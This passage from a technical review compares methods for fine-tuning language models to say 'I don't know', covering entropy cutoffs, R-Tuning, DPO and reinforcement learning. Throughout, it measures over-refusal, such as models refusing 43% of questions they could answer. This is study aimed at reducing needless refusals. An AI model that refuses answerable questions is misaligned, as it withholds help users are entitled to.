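For each dataset and prompt, Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct once at each of their nine entropy cutoffs. They kept the cutoff with the lowest AED on 500 held-out questions from the same dataset, then retrained at that cutoff with three random seeds. The table gives the average AED. R-Tuning labels each question by whether the single standard response is correct. The two semantic-entropy columns use the same sampled answers but different entailment models, the small DeBERTa and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

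| Prompt and test questions | Before fine-tuning | Entropy, Llama | Entropy, DeBERTa | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 |
| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Full sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 |

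R-Tuning-U, which counts distinct strings, does almost as well as semantic entropy on short answers. On full sentences it does far worse than no fine-tuning, probably because it labels too many questions "abstain". When all ten sentences differ in wording, the string entropy is 2.30, above the highest cutoff of 2.25, so all nine cutoffs label the question "abstain". On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, R-Tuning-U's AED with full sentences was 0.654, compared with 0.354 before fine-tuning and 0.71 for a model that refuses everything.

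With full sentences on BioASQ, switching the entailment model from DeBERTa to Llama lowered the AED from 0.438 to 0.353, although the sampled answers were identical. With short answers, the average barely changed. A developer who labels with full sentences may therefore gain more from a better entailment model than from extra samples.

The difference between the upper and lower halves of the table cannot be attributed to answer length alone, because only the short-answer prompt includes examples and the base model's error rate also differs between the two prompts. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the Llama version of semantic entropy lowered the AED by 8% with short answers and 4% with full sentences on questions from the same dataset.

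The same-dataset rows slightly favor the methods with a cutoff over R-Tuning, which has none, because the cutoff was picked on the 500 test questions. The other-dataset rows don't have this problem, and semantic entropy with the Llama entailment model has the lowest average there too. Tjandra and colleagues also plotted all nine cutoffs on other datasets. They found that when the model answered in full sentences, this version gave a better tradeoff between right and wrong answers than the other methods, but no method stood out with short answers. They did not vary the sample count or the temperature.

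### Requiring more correct samples

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on separate sets of labels, each with a different cutoff for the sampled accuracy that counted as knowing the answer. The cutoffs ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. As the cutoff rose, more training questions had the refusal sentence as their target answer, and the fine-tuned model refused more and gave fewer correct answers.

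They also report that the truthful rate rose with the cutoff. This rate is the share of test questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when the label is "unknown". Part of the rise may come from the scoring. If the test labels change with the cutoff, as the definition implies, a stricter cutoff makes more refusals count as truthful. For example, a question that the original model gets right nine times out of ten counts as known at a cutoff of 0.9, so refusing it is an error, but at 1.0 it counts as unknown and the same refusal is truthful. A fair comparison of cutoffs would score every model against one fixed set of test labels.

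At the default cutoff of 1.0, the fine-tuned model refused 65% of the TriviaQA test questions, although only 55% were labeled unknown. It refused 43% of the known questions, and these needless refusals made up 19% of the test set. So a developer who reproduces the share of "abstain" labels exactly may still get a quite different share of refusals.

The training method also changes how often the model correctly refuses. After ordinary fine-tuning on half of the labeled data, Cheng and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. The share of test questions answered correctly rose from 28.57% to 39.30%, and the share of correct refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%.

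Adding a small amount of the ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO can reverse the effect of the cutoff. With DPO alone, the truthful rate was 74.28% at a cutoff of 0.5 and 66.14% at 1.0. With the added loss, the rates were 72.39% and 77.89%. Without it, the model trained at the stricter cutoff sometimes garbled the refusal sentence. The scoring relies on that sentence to detect refusals, so it probably missed some. A developer comparing two cutoffs should read a sample of outputs before trusting an automatic refusal count.

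One of their methods avoids retraining for each cutoff. It combines the ten sets of labels with an eleventh made up entirely of refusals, and puts an instruction stating a confidence level before each question. An operator can then change that level to make the trained model more or less cautious. At the level corresponding to a cutoff of 1.0, the truthful rate on TriviaQA was 75.91%, compared with 74.75% for the model trained on that cutoff alone.

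A second cutoff can protect partly known questions from refusal. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled accuracy to sort questions into three groups. Questions below the lower cutoff get "I don't know" as the preferred response, while those between the two cutoffs get a correct answer. Training also pushes the model away from rejected responses, so the choice of cutoff changes the kind of training example as well as the number. For known questions, which reach the upper cutoff, the rejected responses are normally refusals and the model's own wrong answers. If the upper cutoff is 1.0, however, every sampled answer to a known question is correct, so there are no wrong answers to reject.

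### How the share of "abstain" labels carries over

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* shows most clearly how a labeling choice affects the trained model. The study kept the sampling settings fixed, changed only the method for matching answers to the reference, and trained Llama 3.2-3B on each set of labels. The model adds its "I don't know" token after an answer instead of replacing the answer, so one can check whether the answer it flagged was right.

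The next table compares exact string matching with a language-model judge. The second and fourth columns come directly from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset and matching | Training questions labeled unknown | Test answers marked "I don't know" | Right answers marked | Wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, exact | 67% | 59% | 25% | 73% |
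| HaluEval, judge | 48% | 43% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA, exact | 88% | 67% | 49% | 71% |
| MedQA, judge | 67% | 46% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ, exact | 40% | 31% | 19% | 51% |
| SciQ, judge | 14% | 11% | 4% | 22% |

With the judge's labels, the trained model added the "I don't know" token to far fewer correct answers, which the paper emphasizes, but also to fewer wrong ones. Both numbers fell because fewer of the training examples had the token.

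A standard measure from signal detection can separate a change in caution from a change in discernment. Let z be the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers marked}) - z(\text{share of right answers marked})$$

If the model's doubt is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, a mere change in its threshold leaves d′ the same. Switching from exact matching to the judge raises d′ from 1.29 to 1.36 on HaluEval, from 0.57 to 0.81 on MedQA and from 0.90 to 1.02 on SciQ. So the better labels did help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, mainly on MedQA, but much of the drop in needless doubt came from the smaller share of "unknown" labels. (The same judge also scored the test answers, which may favor the model trained on its labels.)

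The paper also tests the share even more cleanly, by changing the weight of each example without changing any labels. By default, an example counts for one sixth in training if none of the five sampled answers was right, and its weight rises with each correct answer to a full count for five. One alternative weights all examples equally, and another reverses the scale. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the proportion of the total weight on "I don't know" examples, calculated from the published distribution of scores. The second is the percentage of right answers that the trained model marked.

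| Dataset | Default weights | Equal weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 19%; 11.4% | 48%; 22.3% | 65%; 25.5% |
| MedQA | 41%; 21.6% | 67%; 41.8% | 76%; 45.9% |
| SciQ | 3%; 3.7% | 14%; 8.0% | 32%; 11.1% |

On all three datasets, the trained model expressed more needless doubt each time the weight on "I don't know" examples increased. The comparison isn't perfect, because the weights also affect how strongly the model learns the answers themselves.

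Reversing the default weights raised d′ for a second model, Qwen 2.5-3B, from 1.27 to 1.52 on HaluEval and from 0.82 to 0.85 on MedQA, but lowered it from 1.28 to 1.21 on SciQ, as calculated from the published figures. The model became much more cautious but no worse overall at separating right answers from wrong ones.

When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from its own answers, it refused 43% of the questions it knew. That rose to 61% with labels made from Mistral's answers and 81% with labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat. Some of the borrowed labels were wrong for Llama, and the borrowed sets also contained more refusals. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the increase.

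### What more samples did in FiSCoRe

An and Xu come closest to testing the sample count. They varied how many answers (rollouts) the model generates to each question during reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models on TriviaQA. Their reliability score combines two F1 scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. Both reliability and accuracy improved up to about ten rollouts and then levelled off.

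This is weaker evidence about labels than it seems, partly because the share of rollouts that must agree changes with the number sampled. An answer earns the reward for "sure" if its cluster holds at least half the rollouts, rounded up, which is 3 of 5 but 5 of 10. Each answer also counts towards its own cluster, so it needs two matches among the other four rollouts, or four among the other nine.

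Ten rollouts reward confidence more selectively than five. If the model gives an answer 20% of the time and the draws are independent, attaching "sure" to that answer earns the reward 18% of the time with five rollouts and 9% with ten. For an answer the model gives half the time, the figures are 69% and 75%.

Second, the rollouts are also the training data, so ten per question give twice as many examples as five. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average for its question, and that average is steadier with ten. If all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, the comparison gives no training signal. When each rollout has an independent 90% chance of earning a reward, this happens for 59% of questions with five rollouts and 35% with ten.

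A developer could separate the two effects by generating ten rollouts in every run and computing the confidence reward from a random five of them in half the runs. Until someone does this, the levelling off at ten doesn't show that ten samples are enough for supervised fine-tuning, where the labels are fixed before training begins.

### Refusals outside the training data

An and Xu also fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on semantic-entropy labels, following Tjandra and colleagues, using questions from Pararel, a dataset about simple relations between facts. The model kept most of its correct answers on new Pararel questions but lost most of them on other datasets. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

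| Test questions | Original model, plain prompt | Original model, prompt allowing refusal | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 55.3 | 24.0 | 47.3 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 18.1 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 56.4 | 9.2 | 46.4 |

The second column matters because the supervised model's test prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure, and three of the prompt's six examples were refusals. On TriviaQA, that prompt alone lowered the original model's score by 13 points, and fine-tuning lowered it by another 31. Judging from the published F1 scores, the supervised model refused more than half of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had answered correctly.

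Reinforcement learning on the same data did much less damage on TriviaQA and SciQ. But that model also used a different output format, with an answer followed by a statement of whether it was sure.

Tjandra and colleagues saw nothing so severe with semantic-entropy labels. With short answers, their models had a lower average AED than the original model on datasets they weren't trained on. With full sentences, the average was lower with the Llama entailment model and only slightly higher with DeBERTa. The choice of score doesn't explain the disagreement, because An and Xu's supervised model also does worse than their original model on AED. On TriviaQA, it answered only 24% of questions correctly, which puts its AED at 0.54 or more, compared with about 0.32 for the original. A plausible explanation is that Pararel's narrow, formulaic questions taught An and Xu's model to answer questions of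 that type and refuse unfamiliar ones. Tjandra and colleagues used more varied training questions. Neither study tested this explanation, and the prompts and training settings also differed.

The "I don't know" token carries over only partly to new datasets that include unanswerable questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests this on RefuNQ, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The model trained on the judge's labels marked 47% of the answerable questions and 67% of the unanswerable ones with the token. The model trained on exact-match labels marked 69% and 82%, so its extra caution carried over to new data. On SelfAware, another mixed dataset, the model trained on the judge's labels marked 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Labels based on sampled answers train a model to flag facts it can't recall, which is different from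 detecting that a question has no answer.

Refusals can also spread to long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took human-written responses to 3,468 general instructions and removed the claims that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, couldn't recall. For each claim, a second model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice at T = 0.5. A claim stayed if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

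How strict that rule is depends on whether the model's other answers contradict the claim or are unrelated to it. A claim has a 50% chance of passing when 71% of the answers support it and the rest contradict it, but only 17% need to support it if the rest are unrelated. A developer who adapts the rule should therefore check how the judge classifies wrong answers before choosing the counts.

The model refused 4 of 500 requests for a biography after ordinary fine-tuning and 252 after training on the filtered responses. Among the answers it still gave, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused only 3 requests when trained with a different method, which kept claims according to the probability the model assigned to them.

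Rewriting also changed the training data after recall-based filtering. A model turned the remaining claims into new responses and could substitute a refusal when too little was left, so the data could contain more refusals. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the new refusals concerned subjects on which the ordinary model invented facts. The exceptions included some well-known subjects in another test set.

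### Random label errors and a changed share

Changing a labeling setting can affect the trained model by adding or removing random errors in the labels, or by changing how many questions are marked "abstain". The studies above give good evidence about the second effect. The account of random errors below is inference from how fine-tuning works.

Consider a group of questions so similar that the model treats them alike, and let π be the fraction that deserve the label "abstain". Fine-tuning pushes the model's probability of refusing towards the fraction of refusals it sees in the group. If a fraction e of labels is wrong, equally often in each direction, the model sees

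$$\pi + e\,(1-2\pi)$$

If 12% of labels are wrong, a group of questions that should have 20% refusals has 27%, and one that should have 80% has 73%. Neither fraction crosses one half, so with greedy decoding the model would still answer the first group and refuse the second. If a looser definition of doubt instead raises the two fractions to 55% and 95%, the model refuses both groups.

Random errors still shrink the contrast between groups by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. The model then needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to learn the contrast as reliably as it would without errors. That is 1.7 times as many at an error rate of 12% and 1.3 times at 6%, which are roughly the rates for ten and 40 samples per question when true shares are evenly spread. Quadrupling the samples would therefore reduce the number of training questions needed by about a quarter. The real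 reduction is probably smaller, because sampling errors fall mostly on questions near the cutoff, where either label is defensible.

This argument fails if the model memorizes individual labels instead of learning from groups. Training all of a model's weights for many epochs allows more memorization than lighter training. Tjandra and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights and found that their models couldn't fit the training labels exactly, which suggests that some errors averaged out. Cheng and colleagues found a related problem with Llama-2-70b-chat. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many known questions, so they used the last checkpoint instead.

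Changing the sample count n can change the share of questions labeled for abstention as well as the random errors in the labels. If a question passes only when all its sampled answers are correct, and questions' true rates of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/(n + 1) of questions pass. That is 17% with five samples, 9% with ten and 5% with twenty, so the trained model would probably refuse much more at n = 20 than at n = 5. The share also depends on n under the half rule, because of ties, and under a fixed entropy cutoff.

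Temperature and prompt can change both the share of questions labeled "abstain" and how the questions rank by entropy. A developer who raises the temperature, keeps the old entropy cutoff and finds that the retrained model refuses more has learned very little about whether the new temperature gives better labels. Matching the share of "abstain" labels across temperatures removes the first effect and leaves only the change in ranking.

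### A retraining test

To test whether a setting matters for a particular model, a developer can fine-tune one copy of the model on each of two sets of labels that differ only in that setting, such as T = 0.7 and T = 1.0. The training questions, standard responses, training prompt and number of steps stay the same. The developer chooses a cutoff for each set so that both mark the same fraction of questions "abstain", for example 35%, and picks at random among questions tied at the cutoff.

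The test questions need reference answers and one fixed set of labels, made before any fine-tuning. Sampling forty answers per question under the deployment prompt is enough to sort the questions roughly. A question can count as known if at least 80% of its answers are correct, including the greedy one, and as unknown if no more than 10% are correct and the greedy answer is wrong. The developer should report the rest separately, because neither answering nor refusing them is clearly a mistake. A second test set from a different source will show whether refusals spread to unfamiliar questions.

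Each trained model then gets two scores, the percentage of known questions it no longer answers correctly and the percentage of unknown questions it refuses. It helps to split the first score into refusals and new wrong answers, since fine-tuning can also make a model forget. If a model loses 10% of 1,000 known questions, the standard error from the choice of test questions is about one percentage point.

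Each setting needs several runs, because training seeds alone moved the AED of some of Tjandra and colleagues' models by 0.02 or more, and fresh answers would also change some of the labels. The developer should draw new answers and use a new training seed for every run. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, five runs per setting give a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference between two settings. A four-point difference would then be convincing, but a one-point difference would not. A few extra runs with the same labels and new seeds will show how much of the variation comes from training.

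If the model trained with one setting loses fewer known answers and refuses at least as many unknown questions, that setting gives better labels for this purpose. If it loses fewer known answers but also refuses fewer unknown questions, the two models may differ only in caution, since equal shares of "abstain" labels don't guarantee equal shares of refusals. The developer can check by ranking the test questions by the probability each model assigns to the refusal sentence, then treating the top 35% as refused for both. This compares the models at the same refusal rate without further training.

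One additional run trains on labels from the new setting with the old cutoff, which shows the effect of copying the cutoff unchanged. A second trains on the original labels after swapping equal numbers of "answer" and "abstain" labels near the cutoff, which adds random errors without changing the share of each label. If swaps at the rate expected for ten samples barely affect the two numbers, drawing 40 samples per question is unlikely to improve the model's refusals.
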